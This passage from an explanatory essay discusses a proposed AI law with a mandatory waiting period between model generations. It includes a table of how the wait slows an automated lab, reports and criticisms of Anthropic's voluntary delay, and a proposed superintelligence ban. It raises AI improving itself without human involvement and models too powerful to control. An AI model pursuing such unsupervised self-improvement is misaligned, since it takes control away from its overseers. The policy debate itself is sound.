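The waiting period is the most specific part of Amodei's proposal. It would initially last 60 to 90 days, though an agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. It is meant to prevent AI from recursively improving itself without human involvement, while still letting people use AI to help with research.

Suppose a fully automated laboratory could produce a better model every 30 days:

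| Waiting period | Time per generation | Generations a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | About 12 |
| 14 days | 44 days | About 8 |
| 60 days | 90 days | About 4 |
| 90 days | 120 days | About 3 |

The rule would slow this laboratory a great deal, but it would have much less effect on a company that takes six months to build each model. These figures assume that work on the next model stops during the wait. If the company kept working with its previous model, it would lose less time. The limit therefore slows progress most when AI does nearly all the work, which is when people would most need time to examine each new model.

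Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version and has delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The post does accept that Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. These are fair criticisms of a voluntary rule, and they support Amodei's argument for a compulsory one with outside evaluators.

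thezvi supports most of the proposed law but doubts that its risk assessments and tests would have "teeth". He expects that a company determined to evade the requirements could write a report that satisfied them. An agency with the power to block a model would help, but only if it had enough experts to challenge the company's evidence.

Others reject this approach because it lets development continue. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes companies can build it safely. A ban would avoid arguments about which safeguards are sufficient, but regulators would still have to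 decide, before anyone finished training a model, whether it would be too powerful for people to control.
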